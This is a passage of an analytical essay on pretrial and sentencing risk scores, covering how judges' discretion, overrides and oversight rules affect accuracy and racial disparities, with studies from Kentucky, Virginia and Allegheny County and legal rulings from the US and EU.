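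The Dane County table was stricter than the commissioner. The mid-Atlantic algorithm recommended release about as often as judges granted it, so it did not have this disadvantage.

The mid-Atlantic city also built its own tool, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times, while Dane County used a national tool that may have been poor at ranking its defendants by risk. The judges had different information too. Lawyers for both sides argued before the Dane County commissioner, while in the mid-Atlantic city the prosecutor was almost never there and the public defender said little.

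Finally, one commissioner heard nearly all the Dane County cases. If one judge in ten can outperform a good algorithm, it would not be surprising to find one who outperforms a strict table. The Dane County data cannot show whether he would also have done so at an equal release rate, at least not by the mid-Atlantic method, because that method fits a line through judges with different release rates and so needs more than one judge.

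The Dane County result is good evidence against letting that county's table make the decisions, but weak evidence that judges in general rank defendants better than scores do. The mid-Atlantic study is more informative about ranking because it covers 62 judges and removes the effect of leniency. Its result fits RAND's finding that Pittsburgh judges who followed their tool more often also released more people, without more reoffending.

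### Aims other than prediction

All of these comparisons use misconduct as the only measure of a good decision, and judges might reasonably object to that. A judge may know that a single mother is likely to miss a hearing and release her anyway, thinking the risk worth taking. In the data, this decision looks the same as a bad forecast. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

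Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in the city they studied allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and that the court tells judges so. A judge with other aims is still doing worse than the algorithm at the job the law assigns. The researchers concede that such a judge's poor results would not prove that the judge is bad at predicting misconduct.

The researchers also checked several other aims that judges might have. To account for judges who may worry far more about violence than about missed court dates, they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. To account for judges who may go easier on certain groups, such as young people or those with minor charges, they compared judges with the algorithm separately within groups by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. In every group,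 at least 74% of judges did worse.

These checks answer the objection when judges' aims depend on recorded facts. They can't rule out that judges are showing mercy to people whose circumstances are missing from the data, like the single mother. Judges also respond to pressures that the law does not recognise, such as the approaching elections that Angelova and colleagues studied.

Rambachan's test allows for more aims, but it has the same weakness. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that family circumstances could produce a false finding of error if they make a person more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to jail that person. Caring for small children could easily have both effects.

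## Unequal outcomes for defendants with the same score

A judge may have a good reason to release a single mother and jail another defendant with the same score. But the freedom to depart from a score also allows judges to follow release recommendations more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. Checking the score for bias will not reveal this difference, because it arises in judges' decisions, after the score is calculated.

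### Fair scores and fair decisions

A score is calibrated across groups if each value means the same risk in every group. For example, if 30% of white defendants with a score of 4 commit misconduct on release, so do 30% of Black defendants with a score of 4. Defendants are called harmless here if they would not commit misconduct on release. A tool's false positive rate is the share of harmless defendants it labels high-risk, and a judge's is the share of them the judge detains.

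A calibrated tool can have different false positive rates for different groups. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those labelled "high" and 20% of those labelled "low" would misbehave. The first group has 50 people labelled high and 50 labelled low. Of the 60 who would not misbehave, 20 are labelled high, a false positive rate of 33%. The second group has 25 people labelled high and 75 labelled low. Of the 70 who would not misbehave, 10 are labelled high, a rate of 14%.

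Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a general version of this conflict in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. With a calibrated score, the two groups cannot match on both the average score of people who would misbehave and the average score of people who would not. The only exceptions are when prediction is perfect or when both groups misbehave at the same overall rate. The proof also applies to forecasts made by people, so abolishing the tool would not avoid the problem.

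The theorem is about scores, but people often misapply it to decisions. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, point out that calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. Whether they do depends on how the court uses the scores.

The best-known study of bias in risk scores, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), examined how COMPAS, a commercial tool, labelled defendants. The investigation, for the news organisation ProPublica, obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among people who had no new charge within two years, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The company behind the tool disputed the analysis, and other researchers found that COMPAS was about equally well calibrated for both groups.

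To calculate these error rates, Angwin and colleagues treated every score above a cutoff as a prediction of a new crime. The rates would describe actual detention only if judges jailed everyone above the cutoff and released everyone below it, which no judge had to do. Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) found a similar pattern in New York City with a tool that was about equally accurate across racial groups but more likely to mislabel Black defendants as high-risk. No court had used that tool for decisions, so its errors had not sent anyone to jail.

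Biased labels matter if judges respond to them, but discretion can weaken their effect. In the two-label example, the gap in false positive rates is 19 percentage points. Suppose judges would treat harmless people in both groups alike without the tool, and with it would follow a conflicting recommendation 15% of the time, as in Dane County. The labels would then create a gap of only about 3 points in detention rates.

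Discretion can also create a gap where the score has none. Take two groups of 100 defendants, all recommended for release, with 80 harmless people in each. Judges override the recommendation for 10% of one group and 20% of the other, without regard to risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for release | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless | 80 | 80 |
| Detained by override | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless people detained | 8 | 16 |
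| False positive rate of the recommendation | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate of the decisions | 10% | 20% |

An audit of the score would find nothing wrong, yet a harmless person in Group B is twice as likely to go to jail.

This result depends on the judges overriding the score without regard to risk. If they had used private information to detain only the 20 people in Group B who would misbehave, they would have detained no harmless people in that group, despite overriding twice as often. A difference in override rates therefore shows unequal treatment at the same score, but not which group suffered more mistakes. To determine that, researchers need to know how the detained people would have behaved if released, which is the selective labels problem again.

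### One recommendation, two effects in Kentucky

Kentucky's 2011 law recommended release without cash bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, whatever their race. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) compared 383,080 bond decisions that 563 judges made for men before and after the law. Judges were more likely to override the new default for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level.

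Albright considered three explanations for the growing gap between Black and white defendants. Their charges or records might differ, judges in different places might have responded differently to the law, or individual judges might have treated similar defendants differently. Adjusting for charges and records hardly changed the result. Among low-risk defendants, differences between judges explained most of the growth in the gap. Among moderate-risk defendants, the gap remained even when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month. Albright suggested that a judge might read the same "moderate" label as a different level of risk depending on the defendant's race.

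A later version of the work, dated March 2024, covers 142,089 cases from 2011 to 2013. The recommendation raised release without cash bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants, a difference of about 8 points (standard error 3.5). Before the law, white and Black defendants with the same score were released at similar rates. Afterwards, a gap appeared at the scores that carried the recommendation, but not at the higher scores that had none.

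Albright also calculated that if every judge had followed the recommendation and set cash bail for everyone else, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely to be released without cash bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so about two-thirds of it came from what judges did with the scores. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website, attributes the state's disparities to its risk tools and suggests that Kentucky might overhaul the algorithm. A new algorithm could change who gets a recommendation, but it would not by itself make judges apply the same recommendation equally.

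In the 2024 version, most of the gap again came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge's response to the law to differ, the racial gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with more Black defendants had responded less to the recommendation for defendants of all races.

Suppose one judge overrides 5% of release recommendations and another overrides 25%, and neither considers which group a defendant belongs to. If the lenient judge hears three-quarters of the invented Group A's cases and one-quarter of Group B's, and the other judge hears the rest, the override rates are 10% for Group A and 20% for Group B, as in the table. Comparing the two groups within either judge's caseload would show no biased treatment.

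In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a few the share was above 30%. A judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker for every 10-point increase in the Black share of that judge's defendants. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect the recommendation to give them less political protection if a release goes wrong. But the relationship is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so something else about urban courts could be responsible.

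The evidence that Black defendants benefited less is fairly strong, since the difference appears in both versions and remains after adjusting for recorded facts. The evidence on whether individual judges discriminated is mixed. The two versions use different samples, and the later one combines low and moderate risk, which could hide a gap that exists only at moderate risk. Albright's April 2025 version no longer has a section on race.

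### Race and youth in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the effects of judges' discretion on sentencing in Virginia differed between groups of defendants. From July 2002, a statewide tool scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would otherwise face jail or prison. It recommended an alternative, such as probation, for those with the lowest scores.

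The tool added 13 points to a defendant's risk score for being under 30, but only 9 for five or more earlier stays in jail or prison. Judges, however, were 6–7 percentage points more likely to grant an alternative to a defendant under 23 than to an older defendant with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines.

Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after courts adopted the tool, and used defendants it did not cover to account for other changes. The tool raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 percentage points. Judges who used their discretion therefore prevented most of the harm to young defendants by treating people with the same score differently.

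Whether this is unfair depends on what the sentence is for. Young people reoffend more, so a judge who cares only about preventing crime has no reason to favour them, but one who also cares about blame may think a 20-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same act. Stevenson and Doleac expect that judges' reluctance to jail young people also affects bail decisions, which would favour Cole over Dana, who is 40 and has the same scores.

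The results on race are less clear. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Yet Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened statewide racial gaps in sentencing, probably because judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences.

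Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the tool, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Their chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points, though this result was only marginally significant. Part of the increase came from the scores and part from how judges used them. Across the state, when the tool did not recommend an alternative sentence, judges granted one about 3 percentage points less often to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score, a substantial difference given that the average rate was only 16%.

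This is nearly the opposite of RAND's finding in Pittsburgh, where racial gaps were smaller among judges who followed the tool more. The Virginia comparison is exploratory, and estimates of how strongly each judge responded are noisy, so neither result establishes how greater compliance would affect racial gaps elsewhere. That effect also depends on what judges would decide without the tool, because a biased recommendation can narrow a gap if it replaces a judge's more biased decision.

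Virginia judges appeared to use the scores less over time, so any effect on either group may have faded. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people, so a legislature that made the recommendations binding would have to accept both effects.

### An experiment with invented stakes

Court records rarely show how a decision-maker would have judged a defendant without the score. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied this by asking people to predict the risk posed by criminal defendants, with only some participants given a risk assessment to help them. They recruited the participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

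Green and Chen found that using the assessment led people to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. They called this "disparate interactions" because it arises from how people respond to the algorithm. It resembles Albright's 2019 result for moderate-risk defendants, but differences between judges in different counties cannot explain the experiment's result.

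The participants were not judges, had no courtroom experience and could not send anyone to jail. The experiment is good evidence that people can apply a score unequally, but it does not measure the size of the effect in court.

Green and Chen's follow-up, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), examined whether a score also changes how much weight people give to risk. A NeurIPS talk abstract about their joint work, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, reports that participants became more risk-averse when they saw the assessments. In the earlier model of a judge, this would lower the release threshold, *τ*. Two defendants with the same score and the same forecast could then receive different orders only because one judge saw the assessment and the other did not.

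### Where discretion narrowed the gap

Some of the best evidence that discretion can reduce racial gaps comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether to investigate reports of neglect or abuse. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap in investigation rates between Black and white children, and that the workers' decisions cut it to 9%. Pruss attributes the reduction to workers looking at the whole case and adjusting for the tool's limitations.

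*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared decisions at the same hotline before and after the tool arrived and found no significant change in disparities. The two results are compatible because the first compares workers' decisions with those the algorithm would make alone, while the second compares workers' decisions with and without the tool. Discretion could have prevented new disparities that automation would have caused, while leaving existing ones roughly unchanged.

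A software fault had caused the tool to show some incorrect scores, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could also test whether workers' overrides were sensible. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding required a supervisor's approval. Their overrides were therefore related to risk, unlike those in the invented groups.

A hotline worker who has just spoken to the caller may be better placed to spot an error than a Kentucky judge with a few minutes on the phone. The worker also faces different pressures, so the result does not transfer easily to bail. In the Dane County trial, the closest test in a bail court, showing the commissioner the PSA did not significantly change measures of racial fairness.

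### Equal chances and lotteries

Defendants who start with equal chances can still get different results. In the invented court with two commissioners, everyone with Cole's scores starts with a 50% chance of a signature bond, which becomes 30% or 70% once the rota assigns a commissioner. The court could keep everyone's chance at 50% by deciding each bond with a coin toss. Most people would find that outrageous, which raises the question of why the rota is acceptable.

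In the invented court, the hearing brings out something new for 60% of defendants, such as parents in court or a false name, and both commissioners respond to it in the same way. For the other 40%, the order depends entirely on which commissioner is on duty, which is as arbitrary for them as a coin toss. The usual defence of discretion, that a judge decides on the facts of the case, therefore holds only for the first group.

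Individual judgement can justify the different orders in the first group, because the commissioner can point to a relevant difference between the defendants. In the second group, the files are identical and only the commissioner differs, so the only explanation for releasing one defendant and not the other is that their cases came up on different days.

When two defendants have the same score, a court can usually release both, so giving each an equal chance of release is a poor substitute for treating them equally. A lottery can be fair when two patients have an equal claim to one kidney, because it respects both claims when the hospital can save only one patient. Release is scarce in this way only if the court must limit how many people it releases.

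Assigning judges at random stops prosecutors and defence lawyers from choosing a judge who suits them. That is a good reason to leave the choice to chance, but it does not justify large differences between the judges.

A judge might reply that deciding how much risk to accept is part of judging. The law rarely sets a number, and reasonable people disagree about how many missed court dates must be prevented to justify jailing one person who would have appeared. On this view, the strict and lenient commissioners are both doing their jobs. But a person in jail can accept that both positions are reasonable and still object that the outcome depended on which commissioner heard the case. Lee and colleagues describe a similar argument that an algorithm's result is hard to justify on its merits if several equally defensible models would give the same person different results.

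Courts have taken the objection seriously too. *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, notes that a federal appeals court upheld a finding against Harris County's old cash bail system, in which individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

Discretion can also protect people from the effects of an arbitrary choice of model. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score with each application, from one of two models chosen at random. The models were similarly accurate but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. If the university had admitted people by score alone, the choice of model would have decided many cases.

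Randomly assigning judges can at least equalize the chances between groups. If each invented group had an even chance of getting the judge who overrides 5% of recommendations or the one who overrides 25%, both would face an average override rate of 15%. Judges would then detain an average of 12 harmless people in each group, instead of 8 in one and 16 in the other. The average total would still be 24, and each person's outcome would still depend on which judge they got.

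In Kentucky, the place of arrest largely determines the judge, so defendants lack even the protection of a fair lottery. The share of defendants released without monetary conditions ranged from 5% in McCracken County to 68% in Martin County, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Kentucky Has an Arbitrary Justice System Across Counties*. Some of that range may reflect differences between the counties' defendants.

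A court could give its commissioners a common release threshold so that outcomes didn't depend on which commissioner was on duty. The score still wouldn't be binding, because the commissioners would hear about the parents and the false name. With a threshold of 35%, all of the 40% of defendants whose hearings bring out nothing new would get signature bonds. With a threshold of 25%, they would all get cash bail, including the half who would have got signature bonds from the lenient commissioner under the rota.

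## How courts and legislators treat the judge's discretion

Even with a common release threshold, a commissioner would make the final decision on each defendant. American courts have accepted risk scores largely because judges remain free to depart from them. The two best-known rulings, from Indiana and Wisconsin, concern sentencing after conviction, but some bail laws now contain the same condition.

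### Two sentencing cases

Anthony Malenchik, aged 20, pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The judge sentenced Malenchik to six years, with two suspended, and twice mentioned the results of two assessment tools. Malenchik's score of 41 on one of them, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), counted as high risk.

In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence and held that risk assessment tools "do not replace but may inform" a judge's decision. A judge may use a score when deciding how someone serves a sentence, for example whether to suspend part of it or order treatment. The score must not determine the sentence's length, and it does not count as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance, meaning a fact that justifies more or less punishment. The same day, the court applied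 this rule to a man who wanted credit for a relatively low score, as the Indiana Office of Court Services summarises in *J.S. v. State* (2010).

A lower court had warned that scoring models undercut the judge's duty to fit the sentence to the individual. The justices disagreed, saying they trusted trial judges to give the tools appropriate weight. They also noted that defendants see the results before sentencing and can challenge them with evidence.

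Eric Loomis's case raised a harder problem because the developer of COMPAS, the risk tool used, kept the tool's weights secret. Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and a high COMPAS score.

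In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the tool's secrecy made it impossible to check the score's accuracy, that a forecast based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool should not take gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could at least check the 21 listed answers about his criminal record and that the trial judge had independent reasons for the sentence. It added that using a score as the deciding factor would raise problems of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

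The court also required every report containing a COMPAS score to include a warning to judges that the tool's weights are secret, that it had not been validated in Wisconsin, that it might be racially biased and that it needs to be kept up to date. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, doubted that judges could keep the score from determining the outcome. He said in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that a high score will make prison more likely, all else being equal.

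### The same condition in bail law

Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023. A prosecutor who wants a defendant held must now prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant is a threat or likely to flee, and that no release conditions would be enough to address that risk. The statute, *725 ILCS 5/110-6.1*, requires judges to decide each case individually and prohibits them from using a risk tool as "the sole basis to deny pretrial release". This ban applies only to denying release, so it restricts harsh uses of a score more than lenient ones.

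A companion section, the Illinois General Assembly's *Determining the amount of bail and conditions of release*, lets judges use a regularly validated tool to help choose release conditions. The defence must receive the scoring system and may challenge the tool's validity. Loomis, by contrast, had no right to see how COMPAS weighed its factors.

California considered a vaguer rule. Its draft would have required courts to give a score "significant weight" but also said the score was "not determinative". In *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, Upturn objected that this was confusing and would let courts use a score however they liked, as long as it was not the sole basis for a decision. The draft was meant to implement a bail law that California voters rejected in 2020.

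### Can judges provide the expected protection?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green, who also co-wrote the online experiments on risk scores, argues that these policies assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the evidence suggests they can't. People often defer to automated advice even after training, and when they override it, they are usually wrong.

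Much of Green's courtroom evidence concerns judges who detained people despite release recommendations. These overrides show harshness, and sometimes unequal treatment, but they don't prove that each one was a mistake. The later study of the mid-Atlantic city offers stronger evidence of mistakes, because most judges there did worse than the algorithm, although NBER reports that a small fraction did better. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County also caught some faulty scores. People can therefore correct a score's errors, but a defendant can't count on getting a judge who does it well.

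Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame from the officials who choose an algorithm to the people who use it. If a county's table recommends cash bail too often, officials can say that judges were free to ignore it. Green would instead require an agency to justify the tool in writing, show evidence that human oversight of it works, and win public approval before using it. Such a rule would need an exception for pilot tests, since a county can't show how its judges respond to a score without letting some of them see it.

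Green's sharpest criticism of *Loomis* is that it contradicts itself. A score that never changes a sentence is useless, but the justices defended the use of the score in this case partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without it.

The contradiction is real if "determinative" means that the order would have been different without the score. In Dane County, the printout changed the order in at least about one case in eighteen. A ban on determinative scores would rule out those changes, and a score can improve decisions only by changing them. But there is no contradiction if "determinative" means that the judge considered nothing else. The commissioner could weigh the score along with the charge and the record, and the score could still settle a close case. Illinois's "sole basis" wording fits this second meaning better.

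A supporter of human oversight can accept that judges are poor at improving on a forecast and still want a judge there to correct errors. Suppose Cole's missed court date was counted by mistake, because Cole was in another county's jail that day. Without the missed date, the table would recommend a signature bond instead of cash bail. A public defender could show the commissioner the jail record in a minute. The commissioner would only need to see that the PSA had used a false input, not predict Cole's behaviour better than the PSA does.

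This is a good reason to give defendants a hearing, but it justifies only a limited power to depart from the score. The commissioner could correct the record, have staff rerun the table and follow the new result. A judge needs broader discretion to act on facts the formula omits, such as a credible threat against a witness. Both remedies depend on someone raising the problem, which is difficult in a three-minute hearing and harder in Utah, where judges make the first decision without a hearing.

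### A presumption that judges follow the tool

In *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Slobogin proposes that judges normally have to follow a well-validated tool. Developers would have to train it on local data, re-evaluate it periodically, and show that it ranks defendants well and that its scores match actual rates of misconduct. Judges could then detain only people the tool rated high-risk, except in unusual circumstances.

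Only extremely persuasive evidence would overcome the presumption. Slobogin gives the examples of a defendant who has threatened to kill his wife and one who has gained a job and a car since he missed court.

Slobogin expects this to reduce detention sharply. In a study of Cook County, Illinois, the PSA rated 7% of arrestees as high-risk for missing court and 8% as high-risk for a violent crime. Slobogin also cites figures for 2,298 arrestees in San Francisco:

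| Group | PSA recommended detention | Probation department recommended detention | Judges ordered detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24% | 39% | 58% |
| Black | 17% | 43% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 9% | 27% | 52% |

Judges detained a larger share of every group than the PSA recommended, by 48 percentage points for Black arrestees and 34 for white arrestees. These raw figures do not account for differences in charges, which may explain part of the gap.

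Slobogin's other main evidence is the short-lived rise in releases in Kentucky. Slobogin attributes the rise to the PSA, although the state was still using an older points table at the time. The example still supports the claim that advice alone may not have a lasting effect.

The hardest objection is constitutional, because a defendant facing jail can claim an individual hearing, and a strong presumption might leave little to decide at that hearing. Slobogin replies that hearings protect defendants less than they seem to. A judge may treat a hard childhood as a sign of danger, or sympathise more with middle-class defendants. Judges also rarely write down their reasons for detaining someone, whereas anyone can read the PSA's factors.

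Slobogin cites *United States v. Salerno*, the 1987 case in which the Supreme Court allowed detention based on predicted danger and treated it as regulation rather than punishment. But the Court also relied on the procedural protections in the federal law it was reviewing, including a lawyer, the right to testify and cross-examine witnesses, and a requirement that the prosecutor prove danger by clear and convincing evidence. If a high score were enough to justify detention unless the defendant produced extremely persuasive evidence, the defendant would bear much of the burden that *Salerno* left with the prosecutor.

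Cole's case shows how much would depend on the score. Slobogin treats a score of 5 or 6 as high risk and suggests that prolonged detention should require something close to the 40–50% certainty often associated with a lawful arrest. In Montana, about 43% of defendants with Cole's new-arrest score are arrested again. Cole might therefore qualify for detention despite being more likely than not to avoid another arrest. Slobogin also cites a New Mexico study that found a false positive rate of 71% even if only people with a score of 6 were detained. This presumably means that about seven in ten of those detained would have been jailed unnecessarily.

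The constitutional objection has little force against a presumption of release, because a released defendant has not lost any liberty. A legislature could require release below a certain score and let judges decide at individual hearings whether to detain defendants above it. That would achieve most of the reduction in jailing that Slobogin wants. Dane County's table would make a poor binding rule for either release or detention, because the PSA may have ranked local defendants badly.

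### Europe's test of influence

Under European law, it matters how much a score influences the person who makes the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Read literally, the rule would not apply if an official signed every decision without reading it. Green reports that European and British regulators therefore say the human role must be meaningful, not just rubber-stamping.

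In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended the rule to some scores that a company produces for someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman, and the bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. Under SCHUFA's reading, the woman might have had nobody to hold to account for the score, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

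Frequent agreement with a score is weak evidence that a decision-maker draws strongly on it. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city, for example, usually agreed with the recommendation but seldom followed one that conflicted with their own view. The US immigration officers who almost never overrode a detention recommendation look much more like the banks in the SCHUFA case. To apply the European test to bail, courts would need to know how often the score changes the judge's order, which ordinary records do not show.

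The Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, governs how criminal authorities handle data to investigate or prosecute crime. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless the law authorises them with safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The SCHUFA ruling interpreted the GDPR, so it does not automatically settle the directive's meaning, although the key wording is nearly the same.

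The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Its list of high-risk uses includes some tools that assess the risk of reoffending for law enforcement, and tools that help judges apply the law to facts. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or override its output. The Act may not cover a points table as simple as the PSA, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs.

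These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The new date for the listed high-risk uses is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act will then require that people can override a system, but this won't guarantee that they do it well.

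### Lawful discretion and consistent decisions

Courts accept risk scores because judges may depart from them, but the scores make orders more consistent only if judges rarely do. In principle, a judge could have that freedom and still follow the score in most cases. Wisconsin's corrections department, for example, expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases.

Suppose a tool recommends release for a group of defendants, and judges without the tool would release half of them. If judges with the tool departed from only 10% of the recommendations, the variance of their orders would fall from 0.25 to 0.09. That would require them to follow 80% of the recommendations they disagreed with. Judges in Dane County, Utah and the mid-Atlantic city followed a far smaller share.

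At 80%, the judges would arguably be drawing strongly on the score, so the court would be more consistent but would also look more like an automated decision-maker. The conflict would be milder if judges departed from the score only for false inputs and rare facts. But in interviews they give reasons that arise far more often, such as the charge or fear of bad publicity.

### Rules between advice and command

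Gouldin (2024) warns in *Reforming Pretrial Decision-Making* that bail reforms may do too little to change how judges decide. Several rules would put more pressure on judges without making the score fully binding.

One proposal, which *Pretrial Preventive Detention* (2020) attributes to some scholars, is to make a high score necessary but not sufficient for detention. If the law required a new-arrest score of 6, no judge could detain Cole. If it required a 5, a judge could detain Cole only after finding other grounds. Defendants who scored below the threshold would know in advance that they could not be detained, but the rest would still get an individual decision. The rule would work only if judges were also barred from setting unaffordable cash bail, which Wisconsin courts use in place of detention orders.

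Another approach is to require written reasons. Illinois judges must already explain in writing why they detain someone and why milder conditions would not be enough, whatever the score. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5249* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would also require written reasons for refusing to detain. This would remove the small incentive to release that judges have now, when only a decision to detain requires the extra work. Kentucky's experience suggests that a stock phrase such as "flight risk" can satisfy a weak requirement, and Green includes written justification for overrides among the measures researchers still need to evaluate.

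A second person could also review a judge's departures from the score. In Illinois, the defendant can appeal a detention order and the prosecutor can appeal a refusal to detain. To keep a defendant detained, the judge must also find at every later court appearance that detention is still necessary. These reviews can correct a bad order whether or not it followed a score. A rule that sent only overrides for review would leave the tool's mistakes uncorrected when judges followed them, and it would give judges a reason to follow the tool to avoid review. The result of a review also depends on the reviewer's leanings, as it did at ICE, where supervisors reversed some of the officers' decisions to release people.

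Courts could also tell judges how their decisions turn out. Illinois law already requires a state board to collect county-level data comparing judges' decisions with risk scores. HB5249 would add each judge's name and how many detention requests they granted and refused. Those counts would measure how strict each judge is, but not how accurate their decisions are. Judges in the mid-Atlantic study became stricter when facing re-election, and publishing names could lead other judges to do the same.

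A cheaper option is to have judges record a provisional decision before they see the score. Green cites experiments in which similar steps improved people's use of algorithmic advice, though none were trials with bail judges. Recording a decision first might backfire with judges who already treat the score as confirmation of their own view, because writing that view down could make them more attached to it. But the record would show how often each judge changed a decision after seeing the score, so a court could measure the score's influence without a randomised trial.
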